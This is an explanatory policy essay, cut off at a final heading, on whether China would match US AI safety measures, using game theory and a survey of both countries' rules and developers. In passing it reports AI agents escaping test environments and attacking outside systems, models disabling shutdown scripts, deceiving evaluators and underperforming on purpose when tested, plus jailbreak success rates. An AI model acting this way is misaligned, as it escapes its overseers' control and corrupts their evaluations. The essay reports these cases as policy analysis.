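# Would China adopt the AI safety measures that the United States adopts? The incentives on each side

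## What would count as China adopting an American AI safety measure?

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each treats the technology as central to its rivalry with the other. Americans have argued for several years about whether developers should have to test these systems, report accidents involving them, or improve them more slowly. A frequent objection is that China would not do the same, so any restraint the United States accepted would give China the lead.

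In 2023, a Microsoft executive asked a Vox reporter, "if the US slows down, do we believe China will slow down as well?" The executive answered no and drew a comparison to the Cold War competition with Russia. Nonzero's newsletter essay *Fear not the Chinese bots* argues against this view, which it calls the "Because China" argument.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that President Trump answered, "whoever wins AI, wins," and that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China." In a CBS interview that November, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails, so long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position." He added, according to Financial Express' *'China has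 no guardrails'*, "China has no guardrails, by the way."

These remarks combine claims that need different evidence. Trump says that China currently has no safety measures, while the executive predicts that China would not follow if the United States moved first. *With AI, what's more important for the U.S.*, an NPR conversation (Kelly and Feng, 2026), attributes a further worry to Trump and his advisers, that China might promise restraint, then "flake out" and use the time to overtake the United States. These claims need separate evidence because a country with no rules today could still copy American ones later, and a country with many rules might not enforce them.

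The answer may also depend on the measure, and the speakers seldom name one. Trump later told NBC that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When asked what that minimal basis was, he said they had not gone into definitions, HuffPost Greece reported in *Τραμπ* ("Trump").

### The systems and the harms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it on huge amounts of data using thousands of specialized chips. The same model can write software, answer scientific questions and, when it runs as an "agent," carry out long sequences of actions on a computer with little supervision.

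Amodei warned of the most commonly raised harms: cyberattacks, bioterrorism, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he wrote that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Trump called such fears a hoax.

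Other dangers come from the rivalry itself. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. If governments believe that whoever controls AGI can dominate everyone else, they have a motive to go to war before an enemy gets it. Several of these dangers, such as a pathogen or an AI agent loose on the internet, would spread beyond the country that caused them, so each country has a stake in how careful the other is.

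### Five kinds of measure

In the broad sense, a safety measure is any rule or practice meant to prevent serious harm from AI. The measures under discussion fall into five kinds.

- Testing and risk management by developers. A developer checks whether a model can help someone create a pathogen, say, or evade its operators, and then fixes the model or holds it back if the results are bad.
- Incident reporting. Developers tell a regulator, one another or the public when a system causes serious damage or comes close. Amodei proposed that AI companies take in outside evaluators who would report incidents and keep track of safety practices, which puts his proposal partly here and partly under testing.
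- Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal gangs. Developers can train models to refuse certain requests, screen their customers, and guard a model's trained parameters against theft. Open-weight models make this harder, because anyone can download their parameters, run them and modify them.
- Human control of weapons. A person, rather than an AI system, takes the decision to use force, above all nuclear force.
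- Limits on the pace of development. These run from pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models so that safety work can keep up, to an outright moratorium.

The Microsoft executive was talking about the last of these, while Trump's "guardrails" could mean any of the five. China would plausibly refuse to halt its AI development. It is much less obvious that it would refuse to test its models for help with biological weapons, which would hold back its development far less. Some safety work may involve no competitive disadvantage at all. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) imagines a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and also 2 percent more capable, and argues that Americans would want even their adversaries to use it.

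### Three senses of adoption

A country adopts a safety measure unilaterally when it acts regardless of what its rival does, because the measure benefits it either way. Two countries adopt measures in parallel when each takes a similar measure for its own reasons, without bargaining for the other's action. They adopt measures reciprocally when each acts only if the other does too.

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, bases his proposal entirely on the parallel sense. He thinks mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now, but that each government can reduce the risks out of concern for its own national security. He thinks talks between them can help by spreading good testing methods and showing each side what the other is doing. Amodei uses more than one sense in his essay. He said that Anthropic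 would bring in outside evaluators unilaterally. For the slowdown, he wanted more than voluntary action by one company, and asked for standards coordinated among democratic governments and negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China.

The answer to the "Because China" argument depends on whether China would adopt a safety measure anyway or only in exchange for something. In the first case, American restraint concedes no advantage, and no treaty is necessary. In the second, the United States has to know what it is offering and how it would detect cheating.

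A Chinese measure can match an American one even if its legal form is different. Suppose an American law required developers to test whether each frontier model could help someone make biological weapons. A Chinese technical standard would match that law if Chinese developers had to run comparable tests and hold back the models that failed. A Chinese rule that required tests for politically forbidden content would not match it, even though those tests would also be mandatory.

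China already has AI rules, so Trump's remark about guardrails is wrong, at least if he meant it literally. Sheehan describes Chinese AI regulation as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models, but adds that the early rules were mainly about controlling information online. Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, recounts that Ross Douthat, who conducted the CBS interview, told Trump that Beijing did have guardrails, those of a totalitarian state. The better question is how far China's rules deal with pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control.

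China could adopt a measure on paper without following it in practice. An official's statement that China takes a risk "very seriously" is weak evidence, and Sheehan says that American officials could not take anyone's word for it. But he thinks a long technical conversation tends to reveal whether the other side has put real thought and effort into a problem. A published rule is better evidence than a statement, and money spent on testing is better still. The strongest evidence would be a developer delaying or changing a product it wanted to sell because of a test result.

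The same standard applies to Washington. China has nothing to match until someone turns a president's openness to guardrails into a measure. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation" eleven days after the CBS interview.

### When matching pays

A country might adopt a measure regardless of what its rival does, refuse it regardless, or wait to see what the rival does. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a measure gives the country that adopts it a benefit of 3, because its own models become safer, and gives the rival a benefit of 2, because accidents and attacks cross borders less often. If both countries adopt it, each gains 3 from its own measure and 2 from the other's, minus the cost. The two countries are in identical positions, so the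 table gives the result for only one of them, under three assumptions about cost.

| Cost of adopting | Both adopt | It adopts alone | Only the rival adopts | Neither adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 if the rival matches, 5 if not | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 2 | 0 |

When the cost is 1, a country whose rival adopts gets 4 by adopting and 2 by holding back. If the rival does not adopt, the country gets 2 by adopting and 0 by holding back. Each country does better by adopting in both cases, so both adopt without needing to know the other's plans. The possibility of Chinese free-riding therefore gives the United States no reason to hold back, since it would still do better by adopting alone than if neither country adopted.

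At a cost of 4, the result reverses, and each country does better by holding back whatever its rival does. Holding back yields 2 rather than 1 if the rival adopts, and 0 rather than −1 if it doesn't. Both countries therefore refuse and end up with 0, though each would have had 1 if both had adopted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The refusals form an equilibrium, which W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* defines as an outcome in which each side is already making its best response to the other. Trust doesn't help, because even a government certain that its rival would adopt would still gain by holding back.

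The last row describes a measure that is worth adopting only if the rival adopts it too. A slowdown might work like this, because much of the downside of slowing down is losing ground to a competitor who keeps going. If the rival adopts, adopting yields 4 and holding back yields 2. If the rival does not, adopting loses 2 and holding back yields 0. Each country does best by matching the other, so there are two equilibria, one in which both adopt and one in which neither does. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, named after Rousseau's image of hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to settle for a hare alone.

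The outcome of that game depends on what each government expects the other to do. If a government thinks the chance that its rival will adopt is *p*, adopting is worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, and holding back is worth 2*p*. Adopting is therefore better when *p* is above one half. Different payoffs would change the threshold, but there would still be one.

When a measure's cost does not depend on the rival, a country gains by adopting it unilaterally if the cost is below 3, the adopter's own benefit. If the cost is between 3 and 5, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 5, the cost exceeds both benefits combined, and the two countries would be better off without the measure even if they could trust each other completely.

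*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic source for this way of thinking about rival states. A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. Jervis used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, exploiting the other side brings little gain, mutual cooperation brings large benefits, mutual refusal is harmful, and each side expects the other to cooperate. He also argued that the security dilemma eases when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. In AI, that difference is sometimes hard to see. Sheehan notes that working out how to test for a dangerous capability can be very close to working out how to build it.

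The two hard games need different remedies. In the assurance game, credible information about the rival's plans may be enough to secure cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that deserts a cooperating partner gets 2 instead of 1, so an agreement needs a penalty larger than 1. That penalty could be the partner's withdrawal from future cooperation. With it in place, each side prefers to adopt if the other does, which makes the dilemma an assurance game. A country can punish a breach only if it can detect it, and Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, treats the ability to tell cooperation from defection as one of the things cooperation depends on.

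### Which game is it?

Much of the dispute over China and AI safety is about which of these games a given measure resembles, though the people involved rarely put it that way.

Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* belongs in the first row of the table. It argues that the effect of safety rules on the race is so small that even its direction is uncertain. Nonzero belongs in the same row, but because it sees a larger benefit from safety. It argues that if the United States rushes ahead and falls into chaos while China stays stable, America has lost. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and an opponent of the slowdown, came close to the same position. He told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" and pointed to the product liability they would face if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. If he is right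 about the liability, caution benefits the company that exercises it, though a country's costs may be different.

The case for racing usually assumes the second row. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present it as a table in which a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. Only the order of the numbers matters. With those payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. They reject the payoffs, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe even for the winner and that winning may not bring the domination that advocates of racing expect. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence what its opponent does. Their position has the structure of an assurance game. In formal models of technology races, the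 payoffs also depend on other factors, including how far ahead the leader is.

Such comparisons can omit the possibility that both sides hold back, an old mistake that Jervis illustrates with a 1903 British army memorandum. The memorandum was about whether to build a railway toward Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one as well. It covered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and recommended that Britain build. It left out the case in which neither built. The "Because China" argument often omits the equivalent case, a slowdown by both countries, and compares only an American slowdown that China ignores with a race between the two.

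*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, which is a reason not to rely on them too heavily. Governments choose repeatedly among many degrees of restraint, and companies, ministries and militaries within each country want different things. The games can still show what evidence would settle an argument. To tell which game a measure resembles, one needs to know what a country gives up by adopting it, how much of the benefit stays in that country, and whether the country gives up less when its rival adopts the measure too.

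Each government's beliefs about the other also matter. In the assurance game, both governments would prefer to adopt a measure together, but a mistaken belief alone can prevent it. If American officials are convinced that China will never match a measure, they will not adopt it. Chinese officials then have no reason to adopt theirs, so the Americans' prediction comes true.

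## Which AI safety measures do China and the United States already have?

China has binding national AI rules, most of which concern the content that models may produce for the public. The United States has hardly any binding national rules, but some states have passed laws on catastrophic harms, such as those from pathogens, cyberattacks or loss of control. China still handles these harms mostly through guidance. Its lead therefore looks large in the overall number of rules but much smaller in rules about catastrophic harm.

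### How a chatbot reaches the Chinese public

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with other agencies in 2023. *外资企业大模型落地中国* ("Deploying foreign companies' large models in China"), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), reduces compliance to four questions.

1. Does the product generate text, images, audio, video or similar content? A model that only sorts or ranks material in the background may escape the rules. Software that has been on sale for years can come under them once its maker adds a chat window or a summary function.
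2. Does the product serve the public in mainland China? The rules do not cover research, or a tool that only a company's own staff use. Lawyers disagree about services for business customers. Some say a closed group of named customers is not "the public," while others say a standard product on sale to any business is public enough.
3. Who provides the service? The provider is whoever offers it to users, and that includes a company building on another firm's model. Such a company may have to answer for its own service even if the model's developer has already satisfied the regulator.
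4. Which procedure applies? A company with its own model files it with the CAC. A company whose product calls a model already on file goes through a lighter registration with the regulator's local office. The product must then show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

Foreign companies have used both arrangements. Siemens completed a filing for its own model in December 2025, while Mercedes-Benz built its in-car assistant on a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

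Developers must test a model before they can file it. A companion standard requires them to filter their training data and then check the model against a list of 31 risks. The risks include political content the state forbids, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and privacy violations. The list has no separate item for helping someone make a pathogen.

The rules leave another gap on the second of the four questions. Because they apply only to public services, a developer can train a powerful model and run it internally without filing anything. Some of the most alarming accidents so far happened during internal use. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The 2023 rules would not have required a Chinese developer to file anything for the same test.

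Still, companies take the rules seriously. In 2023, Chinese developers delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished writing the rules, and released several major products after the rules took effect that August, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. This is good evidence that Beijing can make companies hold back products they want to sell, but weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because the companies were waiting for legal permission and the rules were largely about content.

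### What Beijing has added

Since September 2025, China has required providers to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Enforcement of China's AI rules intensified in 2026, partly because of this requirement, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). In July 2026, rules on humanlike AI services took effect. They cover companion chatbots and are meant to address concerns about addiction and emotional dependence. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents as the rules approached.

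The measures on agents come closer to addressing loss of control. In May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy asking developers to improve how they detect, interrupt and block improper behavior by agents, and how they recover from it. Under the policy, users should also know what an agent decides on its own and keep the final say. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* ("Risk prevention and compliance for AI agents under the new agent rules") describes the text as a policy document, which makes it weaker than a regulation with penalties, although The Standard calls the provisions rules that "require" action.

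That may change, since China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the first such standard in the world. The draft has no legal force, but if the final standard requires developers to show that they can stop a misbehaving agent, it will be a binding Chinese measure against one form of loss of control.

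Other work is at an earlier stage or has narrower aims. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had started building a test of AI models' safety. Its stated concerns include data leaks and hallucinations (confident false answers). In November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, announced faster work on laws and safety standards covering models from development to operation. He also said developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* ("China plans to issue a set of standards on AI management"). He promised companies transition periods and sandboxes for supervised experiments.

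China's most concrete recent step came on October 16, 2026, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list, banning exports of six and restricting exports of the other 17. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* ("Revising the technology export catalogue, part one") lists AI-assisted network attacks and the generation of malicious code among the proposed bans. The proposal would restrict exports of a large model's core technology, including its trained parameters, if the model took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or met a test for being world-leading.

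The lists are only proposals, but since the day of the announcement companies have had to register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad. This includes licensing a model's parameters to a foreign user. The draft would grant automatic licenses to open-source releases, so it may do little to keep a dangerous open-weight model from spreading. The draft also serves a purpose apart from safety. Charles Li, an analyst quoted in Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, said that Beijing increasingly sees the cyber capabilities of its models as strategic assets.

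### The framework on catastrophic risk

The AI Safety Governance Framework is Chinese officials' fullest account of catastrophic risk. TC260, a national standards committee, has published a new version every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The first version said nobody could rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and seek power. The second, in 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle. It also introduced a system for grading risks (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read it as showing growing concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

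The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), treats loss of control as less hypothetical. According to its preface, AI progress has begun to speed itself up as models learn to improve themselves, and people should watch whether its speed and direction will escape human control. The main text lists models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities, refuse instructions or obtain access without permission. Its reported cases include models that disabled a shutdown script and models that did worse on purpose once they recognized a test. The last case, in which models broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and entered real outside systems, closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did two months earlier.

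An appendix covers agents throughout their life cycle. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's chilling warning about AI risk, and what we should do"), each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve high-risk operations, and operators should cancel an agent's credentials when they retire it. The commentary compares these measures to a company's procedures for hiring, supervising and dismissing staff.

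An American safety researcher would recognize much of this, but the framework defines AI safety more broadly than that researcher would. It counts foreign export controls, which can cut off China's supply of chips and software, among the inherent safety risks of AI. It also names innovation as the first priority. OhmyNews points to further entries with no American equivalent, including ideological security and respect for national sovereignty. A Chinese official who says that China takes AI safety seriously may have several of these in mind.

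The framework is also not mandatory, the law scholar Wen Yuheng said in an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV that appears in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again"). But Wen said regulators could use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, which gives companies a reason to follow it. The framework doesn't specify what happens if a test shows that a developer's model can help make a nerve agent.

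Chinese officials acknowledge gaps in testing. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies check the results, and regulators do spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical center, said China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of a model's guardrails. Both remarks appear in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What version 3.0 of the framework focuses on"). Wang's remark is especially useful because his center helped write the framework, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("Framework 3.0 released").

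I have found no Chinese rule in force that requires developers to test frontier models for catastrophic capabilities and withhold any that fail.

 The agent standard could become the first to come close, depending on what the final text requires.

### What the United States has

The American federal government relies mostly on voluntary measures. Its standard reference for managing AI risk, published by the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers testing, human oversight and the ability to shut a system down. Companies don't have to follow it, as The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* notes.

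The Commerce Department also runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which studies and tests advanced models. QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a repost of a Foreign Affairs article, describes CAISI as part of a layered system in which developers test their own models, independent evaluators test them again, and CAISI can use the work of both to help fix weaknesses before release. The article argues that China lacks the same technical capacity to measure catastrophic risks.

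On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police," and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump has also issued an AI order. Sheehan argued that the order would not hamper competition with China, pointing out that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing had regulated them.

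The binding American rules on catastrophic risk come from the states. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027.

California lets each company write its own safety rules and then holds the company to them. China's filing system requires companies to pass a test written by the state before launch. The Chinese method gives the government more control, but it currently uses that control mainly over content.

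The table compares the two countries' AI safety rules as of December 2026. It leaves out human control of weapons because these rules all govern civilian developers and services.

| Kind of measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and risk management | Compulsory filing and mostly content-related tests for public services; guidance on catastrophic risk; mandatory agent standard in draft | Voluntary federal framework, testing center and company accord; binding duties on catastrophic risk in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
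| Incident reporting | Planned duty to disclose AI risks, incidents and vulnerabilities | Compulsory reports of critical incidents in California |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors | Registration before certain technology exports; proposed export ban on AI attack tools | Developers restrict access to their most cyber-capable models |
| Limits on the pace of development | No general limit | No general limit |

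### What Chinese developers do

Chinese companies have made safety promises like those of their American rivals. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. That December, 17 Chinese companies signed domestic commitments that included testing their models for weaknesses.

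By the end of 2025, none of the leading Chinese developers had published a safety policy like those of the leading American companies, and DeepSeek had released the parameters of its V3.2 model without documenting any safety tests. A company can test a model without disclosing it, but outsiders then cannot tell whether the developer was careful.

The best-known Chinese work on catastrophic risk comes from the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. It wrote a risk management framework with Concordia AI, and in July 2025 it evaluated 18 large language models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, strategic deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, and collusion between AI systems. The lab set two thresholds, a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk.

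No model in the lab's evaluation crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication, but none crossed it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The lab could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. QOSHE says these findings are similar to those of leading American developers. The evaluation shows that China has researchers who can do this kind of testing, but not that Chinese companies do it before they release a model.

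American government tests found that DeepSeek's models had much weaker safeguards than leading American models. QOSHE reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often. When tested with standard jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety controls, DeepSeek's models gave harmful responses 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American models. The American government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but a difference of that size would be hard to explain by bias alone. The tests also predate the releases of 2026.

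On containment, the two countries' models look more alike. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in 2026. Ding and Anderson report that, unlike some American models that summer, it did not try to break into other companies' websites. Some Chinese executives are open about the problem. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-authored a paper that calls the behavior of agents "untrustworthy." Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, instead suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks."

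Company behavior has changed most clearly on cyberattacks. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the parameters. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the export ban that the government had proposed a month earlier. However, Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organizations about vulnerabilities before releasing the parameters in August, two months before the proposal.

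These companies gave up capabilities or openness that some customers wanted, but their measures still provide only partial protection. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, said that removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method can eliminate the risk.

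### Who moved first, and who borrowed

China moved first on compulsory national registration of models and on a national labelling system, and it may do so again with the agent standard. It has more often followed the United States on frontier risks. Many of the concerns in the 2025 framework had already circulated in Silicon Valley, as QOSHE points out, and the Chinese companies that weakened their models' cyber abilities did so months after Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release. The draft export list's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is also the one California uses to define a frontier model, which could be a coincidence, though it is a very specific number to choose independently.

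Sheehan says China's AI policy community has "no issue" adapting good ideas from the United States. Gene editing is a precedent. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. The government first hailed the work, then punished him after an international outcry. It later outlawed unauthorized editing of heritable genes, required central approval for research on human gene editing, and set up a national ethics committee. According to QOSHE, many of these rules now match European and North American ones, "at least on paper."

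The comparison with AI is limited, because editing embryos offered China little strategic advantage and the scandal had embarrassed it. But Beijing did bring its rules into line with foreign standards without a treaty that made this conditional on American action.

China has no close equivalent of California's duty to publish and follow a catastrophic-risk framework. Unlike Amodei, it has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. The United States has no national system that requires developers to file a model before the public can use it. China could close much of its gap through its existing regulatory system. The CAC could expand its list of 31 risks to include help with biological weapons, but it would also have to extend the testing duty to models that developers use only internally.

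## What does China's leadership gain and lose from AI safety measures?

Whether China extends its mandatory tests to catastrophic risks depends on what its leaders expect to gain. Senior officials who write about the dangers of AI tend to put threats to Communist Party rule first.

### Political security comes first

Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency as minister of state security, gave one of the fullest official accounts in September 2026. His essay appeared in a magazine that the CAC publishes. Lianhe Zaobao (2026), in *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* ("China's state security minister names six AI risks"), sets out his list:

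1. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and fake accounts to spread political rumors and stir up conflict.
2. Cyberattacks become cheaper and easier.
3. Spies collect more secrets, and Chinese users leak them by typing sensitive information into foreign AI products.
4. Countries with a lead in AI invoke national security to restrict exports, control technical standards and build closed-source systems.
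5. AI disrupts the way the state governs society.
6. AI transforms warfare.

Chen gives neither loss of control nor AI-designed pathogens a heading of its own. His ministry is responsible for counterespionage, which explains some of the emphasis, and TC260's safety framework gives loss of control far more space. But his ordering follows official doctrine. The Chinese government's 2025 white paper on national security, *新时代的中国国家安全* ("China's national security in the new era", State Council Information Office), has a section on putting political security first. Political security means, above all, protecting the Party's hold on power.

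Beijing wants control over AI for this reason, and some tools of political control would also work for safety. Chen asked for a platform to monitor AI risks, stronger security reviews, and specific laws on AI research, development and use, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Officials could use such a platform to detect agents that disobey their operators, but they could also use it mainly to look for rumors.

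The Party's concern with social order has already produced rules that have little to do with censorship. Sacks (2026), in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* ("What the West has not understood about AI safety in China"), argues that Beijing often regulates after an incident, when the Party needs to look responsive to keep its authority. When Baidu deployed a fleet of self-driving taxis in Wuhan, protests by human drivers caught the leadership's attention. Chinese courts have ruled for people who lost their jobs to AI, and in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court held that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injuries and property damage.

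If Sacks is right, a serious AI accident inside China would probably lead to strict rules fairly quickly. That is less reassuring for harms that might occur without smaller accidents first, such as an engineered pandemic.

Fear for the Party's survival could also make Beijing less careful. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues that Chinese leaders would have more room for precautions if they believed the United States did not intend to use AI to intrude on other countries. If they came to see American AI as a threat to Party rule, they might cut corners on safety or even go to war. Brundage and Werner thought in April 2025 that Beijing did not quite see AI that way yet. Chen now writes of enemies using AI to wage "cognitive warfare" against China, which suggests that at least the security ministry has moved closer to that view.

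### A catastrophe would reach China too

A pandemic designed with an AI model would kill Chinese people whichever country the model came from. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, bases her case for cooperation on this kind of shared danger in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026). She singles out cyberattacks and biology, where small groups or even individuals might gain abilities that once belonged to advanced state laboratories. She also worries that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

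The leadership has made similar statements. The 2025 National Emergency Response Plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, ECNS's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports. He also said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control, according to the full Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026) ("Xi Jinping's keynote speech at the opening of the 2026 World AI Conference"). Sacks describes a CAC-linked September report on frontier AI risks that one could easily mistake for an American or European safety memo. It covers catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI and calls for evaluations before deployment.

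CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable. Officials who see loss of control as an engineering fault have reason to fund tests and shutdown mechanisms, but much less reason to stop development.

Accidents would also hurt an industry that Beijing is counting on. In the same speech, Xi compared AI to a prized horse that should run both fast and steadily. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, made a similar case at a forum in Hong Kong, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He pointed to civil aviation, which continues to innovate under strict safety rules, and urged mandatory incident reporting.

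This is a better argument for government rules than for voluntary restraint. A developer pays the full cost of its own testing, but a scandal at one company can damage every Chinese developer, so each has a reason to test too little. A rule that binds all of them would solve that problem inside China without any American action.

### Standing abroad

China also wants other countries to treat it as a leader in governing AI. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. No member of the G7 or the European Union signed, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. China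 has since invited the European Commission to join. Ambassador Xie Feng also invited the United States in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

This ambition should give Beijing a reason to support safety measures at home, because other governments are more likely to believe a country's appeals for safe AI if its own developers publish safety policies and test their models. But WAICO's members may care more about access to AI. The Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran's delegation to WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, proposed a department for AI ethics, and also pressed for affordable computing power and models and complained about technological restrictions. In July, Xi promised developing countries practical help, including 5,000 training places over five years and a Chinese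 weather-warning system for 30 countries. Beijing can gain a good deal of standing this way without testing whether any model can help someone make nerve agents.

Beijing's wish for standing also affects the form a measure would take. Xi wants the United Nations to play an important role in AI governance, and China hosts WAICO. Beijing would find it easier to adopt a measure it could present as its own or the UN's than the same measure presented as American.

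### Why costly measures look dangerous in Beijing

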